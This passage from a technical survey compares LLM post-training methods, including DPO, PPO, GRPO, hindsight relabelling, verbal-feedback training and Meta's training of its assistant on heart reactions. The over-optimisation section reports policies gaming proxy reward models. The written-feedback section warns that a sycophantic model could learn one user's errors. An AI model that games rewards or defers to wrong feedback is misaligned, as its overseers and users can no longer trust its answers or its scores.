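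DPO was also sensitive to its starting model. On a dataset about safe and helpful answers, it produced safe answers only 55.4% of the time when the starting model had been trained on unrelated demonstrations. First fine-tuning the model on safe answers from the same dataset raised this to 71.8%. PPO reached 99.5% without that step. Iterative DPO reached 99.9%, but the automatic scorer rated its answers much less helpful than PPO's.

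Programming was harder still for DPO. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, PPO raised the share solved from 15.2% to 22.4%, whereas the DPO model solved none and often wrote meaningless fragments. But PPO learned from test results on the policy's own programs, while DPO learned from a fixed set of correct and incorrect programs. On APPS, iterative DPO also used test results on the model's own programs, yet it reduced the 34-billion-parameter model's solve rate on introductory problems from 38.6% to 34.2%. Its training data was still partly offline, because the researchers used a solution from the dataset as the chosen answer when none of the model's five attempts worked.

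In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained models with both methods on the same labelled data. They started from Tülu 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, and changed the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the training prompts in turn. They evaluated the results on 11 tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following.

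| What changed | Comparison | Effect on the average score |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Worst and best of 14 datasets, both with DPO | 51.5 to 61.0 |
| Algorithm | DPO and PPO, averaged over five datasets | +0.7 |
| Reward model | 13 billion and 70 billion parameters, both with PPO | 62.2 to 62.8 |
| Prompts | General prompts and a mix with more maths and code, both with PPO | 62.8 to 62.4 |

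PPO's lead of 0.7 points was statistically significant but much smaller than the effect of the data. PPO did better by 2.9 points on coding and 2.3 on safety, but worse by 2.5 on truthfulness. The whole safety advantage came from one dataset, votes by visitors to the website Chatbot Arena. On the other four datasets, DPO was slightly safer on average. Training on the Chatbot Arena votes lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and 79.4 with PPO. Ivison and colleagues take this as a sign that the site's volunteers tended to prefer more toxic answers.

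A better reward model did not necessarily produce a better policy. Using the larger reward model to choose the best of 16 answers improved the average score by 10.3 points, compared with 5.8 for the smaller one. After PPO training, most of that difference disappeared, except on school mathematics, where the score was 58% with the larger model and 53% with the smaller. Training on questions from the maths test's own training set, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, raised maths accuracy from 46% to 62%. PPO can use these questions as prompts even if nobody has compared answers to them, whereas standard DPO needs a preference pair for every prompt.

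### Offline DPO, online DPO and GRPO

Neither study established whether PPO's lead came from its algorithm or from its use of fresh answers, although the gains from iterative DPO suggested the fresh answers were responsible. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by running DPO with answers of different ages and comparing it with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a relative of PPO that has become common for training reasoning models.

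GRPO does without PPO's value network. For each prompt $x$, the policy writes a group of $N$ answers, and a reward model or a checking program scores them. The advantage of answer $y_i$ is its reward minus the group's average:

$$\hat{A}_i = r(x, y_i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r(x, y_j)$$

Suppose a policy attempts a maths problem eight times, earning 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong answer −0.25. If six succeed, the advantages are +0.25 and −0.75. Rare successes and rare failures therefore have the strongest effect on the policy. If all eight attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

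GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so it cannot single out the step where a solution went wrong, which PPO tries to do with its value network. GRPO otherwise keeps PPO's clipped objective. These experiments used each batch of answers for only one update, so the probability ratio was always 1 and clipping had no effect.

Lanchantin and colleagues varied the age of the answers by keeping two copies of the policy. One generated answers and the other trained on them. After every $s$ updates, which they called the synchronisation interval, they copied the trained model's parameters to the generator. With $s = 1$, training is fully online. With $s = 10$, the generator is never more than nine updates behind. Offline training corresponds to an infinite $s$, because the starting model generates all the answers. This is a favourable version of offline DPO, since many offline datasets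 contain answers from other models.

All runs began with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. For mathematics, a program compared each final answer with the correct one. Each DPO pair consisted of a random correct answer and a random wrong answer to the same problem. For instruction following, the prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and an existing reward model called Athene-RM-8B scored the answers. DPO used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one.

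The first three columns below give the percentage of maths problems solved. AlpacaEval gives a win rate adjusted for length, judged by a November 2023 version of GPT-4. Arena-Hard is a similar test with harder prompts, judged by GPT-4o.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
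| Semi-online DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 5$ | – | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

On AlpacaEval, online DPO scored 29.9 points higher than offline DPO and 7.9 points higher than GRPO. GRPO scored higher than online DPO on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge, but online DPO did better on the other three combinations of test and judge. In mathematics, the online and semi-online methods scored too close together to rank.

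Every DPO run in the table, including the offline one, relied on a reward model or a checking program to label its pairs, and the online version is essentially the standard RLHF pipeline with DPO's loss in place of PPO's. The table is therefore not a contest between DPO and reinforcement learning. The difference between the strong and weak results is how recently the model had generated the answers it trained on. This is clearest in the instruction-following experiments, where the DPO runs shared the same main settings. In mathematics, the online and semi-online runs also updated the reference policy periodically, while the offline run did not, which may account for part of the gap.

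The answers did not always have to come from the latest version of the policy. In mathematics, updating the answer-generating model every 100 steps ($s = 100$) worked as well as updating it every step, and longer intervals let developers generate many answers in parallel. But in instruction following, training was too unstable at $s = 100$, and at $s = 10$ the Arena-Hard score was closer to that of offline DPO than to that of online DPO. The safe interval also depends on how fast the policy changes. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small reasoning model, describes a reinforcement learning run with a high learning rate and about 19 updates for each set of answers. The reward eventually collapsed as the policy moved too far from the version that had generated the answers, so the developers returned to an earlier checkpoint.

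No people judged the answers in these experiments, and language models used as judges have biases that adjusting for length does not remove. Lanchantin and colleagues tested only one starting model, and their standard errors reflect repeated sampling of answers rather than repeated training runs. They also used KL penalties of different strengths for DPO and GRPO, so the differences between the two methods may partly reflect tuning.

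Improvement on one kind of task did not carry over to the other. Online DPO on the WildChat prompts raised the 8-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval win rate, with GPT-4o as the judge, from 32.0% to 62.8%, above the 43.5% scored by the much larger Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. But the small model's accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%, compared with 67.2% for the large one.

The order of training also mattered. When the researchers trained the model on mathematics and then WildChat, its Math500 accuracy ended at 33.3%, well below where it had started. Reversing the order gave 54.7% on Math500, and the AlpacaEval win rate rose to 71.9%. Training on both at once gave 57.3% on Math500 and 65.6% on AlpacaEval.

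### Why fresh answers help

It is not obvious why fresh answers generated during training should help in these experiments. A reward model trained on the old comparisons scores these answers, so online training uses no more information about people's preferences than offline training does.

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) examined several possible reasons for this gap. Online and offline training both used the IPO loss, and an 11-billion-parameter preference model supplied judgements in place of people. The researchers used this model to relabel four datasets. They trained offline policies directly on the relabelled data, and for online learning they used the same data to train a smaller preference model. At the same KL divergence from the starting model, online policies generally had higher win rates. Tuning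 is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training.

They first asked whether online training simply sees a wider variety of answers. They saved all the answers and labels from an online run, shuffled them, and trained a new policy on them offline. In the original order, this data would reproduce the online run exactly. After shuffling, it was little better than the ordinary offline data, except on the Chatbot Arena task. A small amount of shuffling did not hurt performance, which fits the later finding that training still works when answers are somewhat out of date.

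Training on better answers did not close the gap either. When both answers in each pair came from a strong, fully trained online policy, offline training improved the starting model only slightly. It worked better when at least one answer came from the starting model, probably because a policy learns little from a comparison between two answers it would almost never write.

The offline policies identified the preferred answer in the original dataset 60–70% of the time. The online policies did no better than guessing at this task, but they wrote better answers. Larger policies, with up to 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap between online and offline training only slowly. Tang and colleagues conclude that learning from the current policy's own answers is important in itself.

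Xu and colleagues give an example in which a prompt has three possible answers and the only preference pair marks answer 1 as better than answer 2. The DPO loss is as low as possible for any policy that never gives answer 2, including one that gives answer 3 in 90% of cases. Nothing in the data discourages this, even if answer 3 is terrible. In online training, a policy that drifted towards answer 3 would soon generate it, and the reward model could then score it badly. The KL penalty would also apply directly to that answer.

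Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that this kind of explanation is incomplete. They prove that online and offline methods reach the same result if the policy and the reward model can express the same rewards and training finds the best solution for each. They then trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using the same DPO loss, starting model and number of updates for both methods. Online DPO still beat offline DPO by about 10 to 12 percentage points, and the gap stayed roughly constant as they changed the amount of preference data. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely improved the results.

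Their explanation is that judging an answer is often easier than writing one, much as Shi and colleagues argue that a reward model is easier to learn than a policy. Online training can then use a fairly simple reward model to limit its search to policies that score well under it. Swamy and colleagues also found that a reward model much smaller than the policy was about as good at choosing the best of several summaries as one the same size as the policy.

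If this is right, the online advantage should vanish when judging is as hard as writing. They tested the prediction in two ways:

- When the task was to write a two-word summary, an extra round of online DPO improved the win rate by only about 1 percentage point.
- When the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a human-written summary's wording appears in the same order, the extra round gave no improvement. Judging an answer by this measure requires knowing the human summary, and anyone who knew it could simply copy it.

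Both results fit the prediction, but other explanations are possible. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a fixed dataset may cover them well enough for offline training. With ROUGE-L, a reward model that has not seen the human summary for a prompt cannot reliably predict the score, and a poor reward model does little to help online training. The two accounts are also compatible. A reward model may be easier to learn than a policy, and its scores may be most useful on answers that the policy is currently likely to give.

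### When more training makes answers worse

Training a policy on fresh answers does not prevent reward hacking, and researchers call the resulting loss of quality over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Repeatedly asking people to judge the policy would have been too expensive, so a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model stood in for them. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They trained policies against the proxies with PPO and tracked the scores from both the proxy and gold models.

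The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the change in the gold score followed the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. A larger $b$ means that the decline comes sooner. As a made-up example, take $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$. The gold score peaks 1.8 points above its starting value, at a divergence of about 20. By a divergence of about 148, it has fallen back to where it began, although the proxy score suggests that the policy is better than ever. For any positive $a$ and $b$, the whole gain disappears at about 7.4 times the divergence of the peak.

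Larger proxy models had a smaller $b$, so policies could train against them for longer before quality fell. More comparisons also helped, although *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues did not identify an explicit law for the amount of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

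The KL penalty slowed the policy's movement but did not improve the gold score at any given divergence, so its effect resembled stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend on their settings. Their gold model was also perfectly consistent, whereas people often disagree, so the curves may look different with human judges.

DPO can also over-optimise, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO, IPO and a related method called SLiC to train models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They tried seven values of $\beta$ and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the policies moved further from the reference policy, the win rate rose and then fell, and Gao and colleagues'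 formula fitted the pattern well. With a weak KL constraint, most runs did best within the first quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated soonest, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

Neither of the usual training statistics, the DPO loss and accuracy at picking the chosen answer, predicted the policy's win rate well. Developers who watch only these numbers can train well past the best point, so they also need to sample and evaluate answers during training. A correction for length did not prevent the decline in win rate, which suggests that length was not the only flaw the models had learned to exploit.

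The best time to stop training also depends on the measure. When Ivison and colleagues trained with PPO for longer, AlpacaEval results improved, but scores fell on school mathematics and on a test of exact instruction following.

### DPO before reinforcement learning

Some recent training recipes use both DPO and reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. After supervised fine-tuning, the Olmo 3 Think models go through DPO and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the reward comes from checks such as whether a maths answer is correct or a program passes its tests. The institute used the same three stages in 2024 for Tülu 3, an earlier family of models.

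The DPO stage uses delta learning, which relies on a clear difference in quality between the chosen and rejected answers. A stronger model writes the chosen answer and a weaker model writes the rejected one, so the preferences do not come from people comparing answers. DPO's role here is to improve reasoning before reinforcement learning, and its success is little evidence of how well it learns from human approval.

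To test whether the DPO stage helped, the developers ran 1,000 steps of RLVR on two versions of their 7-billion-parameter model, one with DPO and one with only supervised fine-tuning. Both improved, and the version with DPO had the best overall results. The gap narrowed on some tests that RLVR targeted directly. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, RLVR added little to the DPO version, and the other version nearly caught up. The DPO version had also received an extra stage of training on other models' answers, so its lead reflects that data as well as the DPO loss.

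*Limite 1B* shows a similar recipe still in use in November 2026. Its developers first trained the model to imitate another model's answers, then applied DPO, and then did two runs of reinforcement learning. They returned to supervised fine-tuning before a third reinforcement learning run, the only one that used a critic, another name for PPO's value network.

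## Hindsight Instruction Relabelling and other ways to turn feedback into instructions

PPO, DPO and GRPO reduce feedback to a score or a choice between answers. Instruction-based training writes the feedback into the prompt as text, then trains the model with the same imitation loss developers use for demonstrations. Even a bad answer becomes a usable example once the prompt describes it accurately. The idea comes from reinforcement learning for robots, where a robot arm that misses its target can still learn how to reach the place it ended up.

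### Relabelling a failed answer

*The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Hindsight Instruction Relabelling (HIR), which alternates between two phases. In the first, the model answers questions under the instruction "Generate a correct answer to this problem", and a program checks each answer against the dataset. In the second, the program changes the instruction on every failed answer to "Generate a wrong answer to this problem". The model then trains on the successes and the relabelled failures, and the cycle repeats with the updated model.

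One question lists six fruits and three musical instruments and asks how many fruits there are. Suppose the model answers 9 because it counted everything. Filtered imitation, which trains only on correct answers, would discard this attempt. HIR keeps the question and the answer but changes the instruction to ask for a wrong answer, so the attempt becomes an example of following the instruction successfully. After training, users ask only for correct answers.

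The model could still learn to ignore the instruction and answer 9 in both cases. To discourage this, Zhang and colleagues add a contrastive term to the loss. If $x_i$ is a question together with its relabelled instruction and $y_i$ is the answer, the full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}} + 0.001\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{entropy}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}} = -\sum_i \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x_i)}{\sum_k \pi(y_i \mid x_k)}$$

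The sum over $k$ covers all the prompts in the batch. The contrastive term is small when an answer is much more likely under its own prompt than under the others. In a batch of two prompts, if the answer 9 has a probability of 0.3 under its own prompt and 0.1 under the other, it contributes $-\log(0.3/0.4)$, or 0.29. If both probabilities were 0.2, it would contribute 0.69. The other prompts in a batch can contain different questions, so the term does not always compare two instructions for the same question.

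The entropy term is the negative of the entropy of the model's output, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability. Minimising this term keeps the answers varied, so the model does not settle on one kind of answer before finding a correct one.

### Results on 12 reasoning tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested HIR on 12 tasks from BigBench, a large collection of tests for language models. They trained on 80% of each task's questions and tested on the rest. Most experiments used FLAN-T5-large, a model with about 780 million parameters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and the averages weight the 12 tasks equally.

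| Training | Average of 12 tasks | Tracking five shuffled objects | Geometric shapes | Word sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8 | 15.6 | 9.7 | 1.1 |
| PPO | 34.7 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 1.1 |
| Filtered imitation | 56.2 | 15.6 | 66.7 | 3.4 |
| HIR | 67.7 | 61.2 | 90.3 | 3.4 |
| Imitation of the dataset's answers | 64.1 | 17.0 | 90.0 | 24.7 |

The paper's text gives HIR's gains as 11.2% over PPO and 32.6% over filtered imitation, but its detailed results show that these figures are swapped. HIR leads PPO by about 33 percentage points and filtered imitation by about 11.5.

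The lead over PPO is little evidence of how well PPO can perform, because a weak set-up can make it look much worse than it is, as in Xu and colleagues' programming experiments. The researchers tested 16 combinations of settings on one task and used the best for all 12. That combination had the lowest learning rate they tried, so a lower one might have worked better. They also let PPO change only two of the model's layers. On five of the tasks, the PPO model was no better than the untrained one.

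Filtered imitation is a fairer comparison because it used the same code and settings as HIR. More than half of HIR's lead over it came from two tasks, which involved tracking five and seven objects as people swapped them. On the other ten tasks, the average lead was 6 points. Word sorting shows a limit of relabelling, which can mark an answer as wrong but doesn't provide the right one. A model that almost never sorts the words correctly therefore has few correct answers to learn from, whereas imitating the dataset's answers provides them directly.

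The smaller FLAN-T5-base gained about as much from HIR on average as the large model. However, removing a single component of the method could sharply reduce accuracy. Without the entropy term, accuracy on geometric shapes fell from 90.3% to 47.2%. Removing label smoothing, which trains the model towards slightly less than full certainty, cut accuracy on a logic task from 91.7% to 23.3%, below the untrained model's 33.3%. The paper reports no test without the contrastive term, so that term's contribution is unknown.

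In these experiments, a script checked whether each answer was correct, and no person approved or disapproved of any answer. Such a check is consistent and always available during training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that HIR could use human judgements by turning a reward model's score into an instruction, such as a request for an answer that ranks at about 75% in the training data. They did not try this, and it would need the reward model that HIR otherwise avoids.

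### Chain of Hindsight

*Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback*, by Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023), uses human judgements. It puts both answers from a preference pair into one training text, with a label before each. For a request to explain neural networks to a six-year-old, the text would contain the request, "Bad", the rejected explanation, "Good" and the chosen explanation. The model learns to predict the words of the answers but not the labels. After training, developers add "Good" to the prompt to request a good answer.

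Showing the model the rejected answer alongside the chosen one lets it learn what separates them. It also makes the model more likely to copy, because the two answers are often similar, so the researchers hid up to 5% of the earlier tokens at random during training. They wrote the labels from templates, some more detailed than "Good" and "Bad", so the method used people's choices but not comments in their own words.

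The data came from human comparisons of summaries, conversations and answers to questions, and the starting models included GPT-J. For the evaluation, 75 hired labellers compared Chain of Hindsight with several alternatives. These included an RLHF model trained with PPO and a model that learned from one labelled answer at a time, much as in HIR but without the extra loss terms.

| Task | Opponent | Chain of Hindsight preferred | Opponent preferred | Tie |
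|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | RLHF with PPO | 45.3% | 30.8% | 24.0% |
| Summaries | One labelled answer at a time | 42.3% | 29.6% | 28.2% |
| Dialogue | RLHF with PPO | 36.9% | 23.4% | 39.8% |
| Dialogue | One labelled answer at a time | 36.8% | 22.1% | 41.0% |

Excluding ties, Chain of Hindsight won about 60% of its comparisons with RLHF on each task. The method that uses a single label in the prompt did about as well against Chain of Hindsight as RLHF did, so it may have been roughly as effective as this version of PPO, although Liu and colleagues say they tuned PPO for the best possible results.

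The lead over RLHF was smallest for the accuracy of summaries, at 38.7% to 31.8%, and largest for how much of the original post they covered, at 49.2% to 28.9%. In the dialogue test, labellers read existing conversations in which the researchers had replaced each reply with one from the model, so the human side could not react to the new replies. The more detailed labels helped only a little. Labellers preferred the model trained with them in 15.1% of comparisons and the model trained with plain labels in 10.6%, and called the rest ties.

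### What conditioning on approval achieves

Both methods train a model to produce different answers for different labels, then ask for the label that people like. Statisticians call this conditioning. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that a user approves of answer $y$. If the answers come from the reference policy and the model learns perfectly, a request for an approved answer gives

$$\pi(y \mid x, \text{approved}) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, p(y)}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, p(y')}$$

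Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B. The reference policy gives A 80% of the time, and half of users approve of it. It gives B 20% of the time, and 90% of users approve. Its expected approval rate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58. B makes up 0.18/0.58, or 31%, of approved answers, so the conditioned policy gives B 31% of the time and has an expected approval rate of 0.62.

| Policy | Probability of B | Expected approval |
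|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Conditioned on approval | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| KL-penalised optimum, reward $p(y)$, β = 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| KL-penalised optimum, reward $\log p(y)$, β = 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Conditioning still gives A, the less popular answer, most of the time, because A appears often and half of its appearances earned approval. In general, conditioning raises the approval rate by the variance of $p(y)$ divided by its mean, which here is 0.0256/0.58, or about 0.04. The gain is small whenever users approve of most answers at similar rates. If the feedback is correctness instead, each answer has a $p(y)$ of 0 or 1, and perfect conditioning would remove every wrong answer. HIR's gains on reasoning tasks are therefore a poor guide to what it would do with thumbs-up data.

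Conditioning is also a special case of the KL-penalised objective. The best policy under that objective is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. If the reward is $\log p(y)$ and β is 1, the exponential equals $p(y)$, so the best policy is the conditioned policy. With PPO or DPO, developers can lower β to give approval more weight. Conditioning has no such setting, but repeating it has a similar effect. If developers sample from the conditioned policy, collect new feedback and condition again, B's probability rises to 0.45, then to 0.59 after a third round. Ten rounds would give the policy in the last row of the table.

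Filtered imitation has the same target as a single round of conditioning, because the approved answers follow exactly the distribution that conditioning aims to learn. HIR's advantage over filtered imitation must therefore come from what a model learns from its failures when data is limited.

### Comments as a description of the answer to write

The same formula works for any comment, with $p(y)$ as the probability that the answer would receive that comment. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) use this in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* to train a "feedback-conditional policy". The training prompt contains the comment that an answer received, followed by the original request, and the model learns to write that answer. Users can later supply the comment they want to be able to make, for example that the reasoning is correct and concise.

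In the offline stage of training, Qwen2.5-7B, a model without instruction training, wrote eight answers to each problem. The researchers chose one correct and one incorrect answer, and GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, commented on both. In the online stage, the model was given a favourable comment as the target for its answer. GPT-5-nano then commented on the actual answer, and the model trained on that answer paired with the new comment. If the target was "correct and clear" but the new comment was "incomplete", the model learned to associate the answer with "incomplete".

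| Training | Five mathematics tests | Three general reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Filtered imitation | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Feedback-conditional, offline only | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Filtered imitation, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Feedback-conditional, offline then online | 38.7% | 47.8% |

The full method roughly matched the best alternative in each column. Offline, it did slightly worse than filtered imitation. Most of its improvement in mathematics came from the online stage, as expected from the earlier comparisons of online and offline DPO. The online stage also repeats the conditioning, which should strengthen the conditioning's effect, judging by the two-answer example.

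The model learned to use the comments. On the MATH500 test, it solved 68.5% of problems under a favourable comment and 17.1% under a harshly negative one, compared with 63.8% before training. When the comment mentioned superfluous code, 74.3% of the model's answers contained code. But when the favourable comments praised concise answers, the answers became shorter each round and training grew unstable, so the researchers removed comments about length.

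Luo and colleagues used numerical scores and checks of correctness to prepare their experiment's data, although they present the method as working without either. They used information about which answers were correct in the offline stage, and numerical scores to identify the favourable comments. The comments also did not come from people. In a comparison with simpler settings, average accuracy in mathematics fell from 35.3% to 32.8% when GPT-5-nano imitated casual users instead of professional reviewers. The small drop suggests that the method tolerates vague wording, though real users also make mistakes and disagree with one another.

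### Comments as information for a better attempt

A comment can also help a model learn how it should have answered. Suppose a user asks for a Python function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the model writes `range(1, n + 1)`. The user replies that n should not be included. A feedback-conditional policy would learn to write this code when prompted for an answer that would receive this complaint, but the complaint would not directly teach it what to write instead.

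Self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* by Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), uses the complaint to correct the original answer. The current model plays two roles. As the student, it sees only the request $x$ and writes an answer $y$. As the teacher, it also sees the feedback $f$, and the software calculates the probabilities it would now give to each next token of the same answer. Training moves the student towards the teacher by minimising

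$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDPO}} = \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big)$$

with the teacher's probabilities held fixed. In effect, each token has its own advantage, the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's. If the complaint cuts the probability of the plus sign from 0.9 to 0.3, its advantage is −1.1. A token whose probability does not change has an advantage of zero. GRPO would penalise every token in the failed answer equally.

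Hübotter and colleagues tested the method on 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest questions. The feedback consisted of error messages and failed tests, and the teacher also saw a correct solution if the student had found one in another attempt. Qwen3-8B started at 27.9%. GRPO raised this to 41.2% and SDPO to 48.8%, and SDPO matched GRPO's final score after generating a quarter as many answers. In a shorter comparison, the model reached 39.9% with only the error messages and test results, 42.6% with only its own correct solutions and 48.3% with both.

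SDPO's advantage over GRPO may be smaller than in these figures. Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation*, repeated the comparison with the same model and a similar set-up, and obtained 47.3% for SDPO and 45.6% for GRPO. Most of the gap closed because GRPO did better than in the earlier comparison. SDPO also needs a model that can make good use of feedback. Hübotter and colleagues found that its lead grew with model size, and that it did worse than GRPO on a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

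Feedback of this kind is most useful when the model has not yet solved a problem, since GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all fail. On nine very hard programming questions, SDPO, training on one question at a time, found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of runs. Repeated sampling from the unchanged model succeeded in 41.5%, and showing the model its earlier feedback in a long conversation succeeded in 35.6%.

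*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method. The model receives a critique of its first answer, writes a complete revised answer, and is trained to produce that revised answer on its first attempt. The weight on each revision is like a GRPO advantage, except that the average reward of the first attempts is subtracted from the revision's reward.

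With Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars from 5.8% to 80.2%, compared with 37.3% for GRPO. The gain over GRPO was much smaller on MATH500 (54.8% compared with 52.6%). Results were worse when the feedback stated only whether the answer was correct, so the content of the critiques mattered. But the critic was a 235-billion-parameter model, and some of the improvement may come from knowledge in the larger model's critiques.

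### When the criticism is wrong

Computer error messages are usually accurate, but users' complaints may not be, and mistaken feedback affects the two methods differently. Suppose a model correctly says that people first landed on the Moon in 1969, and a user objects that it was 1968. A feedback-conditional policy learns to say 1969 when the prompt contains that objection. It loses an example of a good answer, but it is not trained to say 1968. Mistaken praise does more harm to this kind of policy, because if users often approve of the wrong date, the model learns to give it when developers ask for an approved answer.

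With SDPO, the result depends on how readily the model defers to the user. If the objection makes the model more likely to answer 1968, training teaches it to give that date even when nobody objects. If the model keeps its original answer, training changes little. A sycophantic model would therefore learn one user's mistake and repeat it to others. In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of training with written feedback, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) warn of a similar danger for methods that keep criticism in the training prompt, since models may learn to follow it even when it is wrong.

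Li and colleagues found that SDPO collapsed when they trained with it on difficult mathematics problems, while GRPO kept improving and reached 83.8% on MATH500. They suspect that imprecise feedback reinforced wrong reasoning steps. SDPO also collapsed on a model without instruction training, perhaps because the model could not interpret the feedback. These explanations are untested, because the researchers did not run a comparison that varied only the accuracy of the feedback.

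Their own method also trains the teacher, using a loss similar to KTO's to make correct answers more likely and incorrect ones less likely when the teacher sees the feedback. The teacher can then learn how much to rely on that feedback. This raised the LiveCodeBench score from 47.3% to 49.6% and delayed, but did not prevent, the collapse in mathematics. Song and colleagues instead give a negative weight to a revision that follows bad advice and fails the reward check. Both remedies need a reliable way to judge the final answer, since a reward based on the same user's approval would favour the wrong year, 1968, in the Moon landing example.

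## Meta's chatbot trained on heart reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained versions of its assistant, Meta AI, to collect more heart reactions, then tested them on its users. A user leaves a heart by holding a finger on one of the chatbot's messages and picking the emoji. About one message in a thousand gets a heart. The approval rate among ordinary users was both the training target and the main measure of success, whereas most of the experiments so far relied on hired labellers, language models or checking programs.

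### Why Meta chose hearts

The researchers wanted a reaction that was common enough to supply training data, easy to read as positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. To test the link to satisfaction, they looked at whether new users were still active between 8 and 14 days after their first day. Their regression controlled for how many prompts each person sent on the first day and how many images they asked for.

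| Share of first-day messages with this reaction | Change in the odds of returning for each 10-point rise |
|---|---|
| Heart | +8% |
| Thumbs-up | +5% |
| Thumbs-down | −7% |

Hearts had the strongest positive link to people returning, but a change of 10 percentage points is 100 times the reaction's average rate of 0.1%. Meta's most successful model raised the rate to about 0.128%. If the same relationship held for such small changes, and if hearts caused people to return, the odds of returning would rise by about 0.02%. The true effect could be smaller, because people who already enjoy the chatbot are probably more likely both to leave hearts and to come back.

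### Predicting a heart

Hearts are too rare to use directly as rewards during training. Each of Meta's training steps used 128 answers, so real users would have given about one heart every eight steps. KTO can learn from single reactions without a reward model, but Han and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate the chance that an answer would receive a heart. The classifier was based on Llama 3 8B, and its input was up to ten turns of the conversation, the user's latest prompt and the chatbot's answer.

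The training set had a million examples, and the researchers raised the share with hearts from 0.1% to 10%. This gave the classifier more positive examples to learn from but also inflated its estimates. It multiplied the odds of a heart by about 111, so a score of 2% corresponds to a real chance of about 0.02%. The scores are still useful for ranking answers.

On 5,000 later conversations, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.85, meaning that a randomly chosen message with a heart scores higher than a randomly chosen one without 85% of the time. But the two messages usually come from different conversations, so the classifier could often get the order right by recognising a cheerful user. Training a policy requires the classifier to rank different answers to the same prompt.

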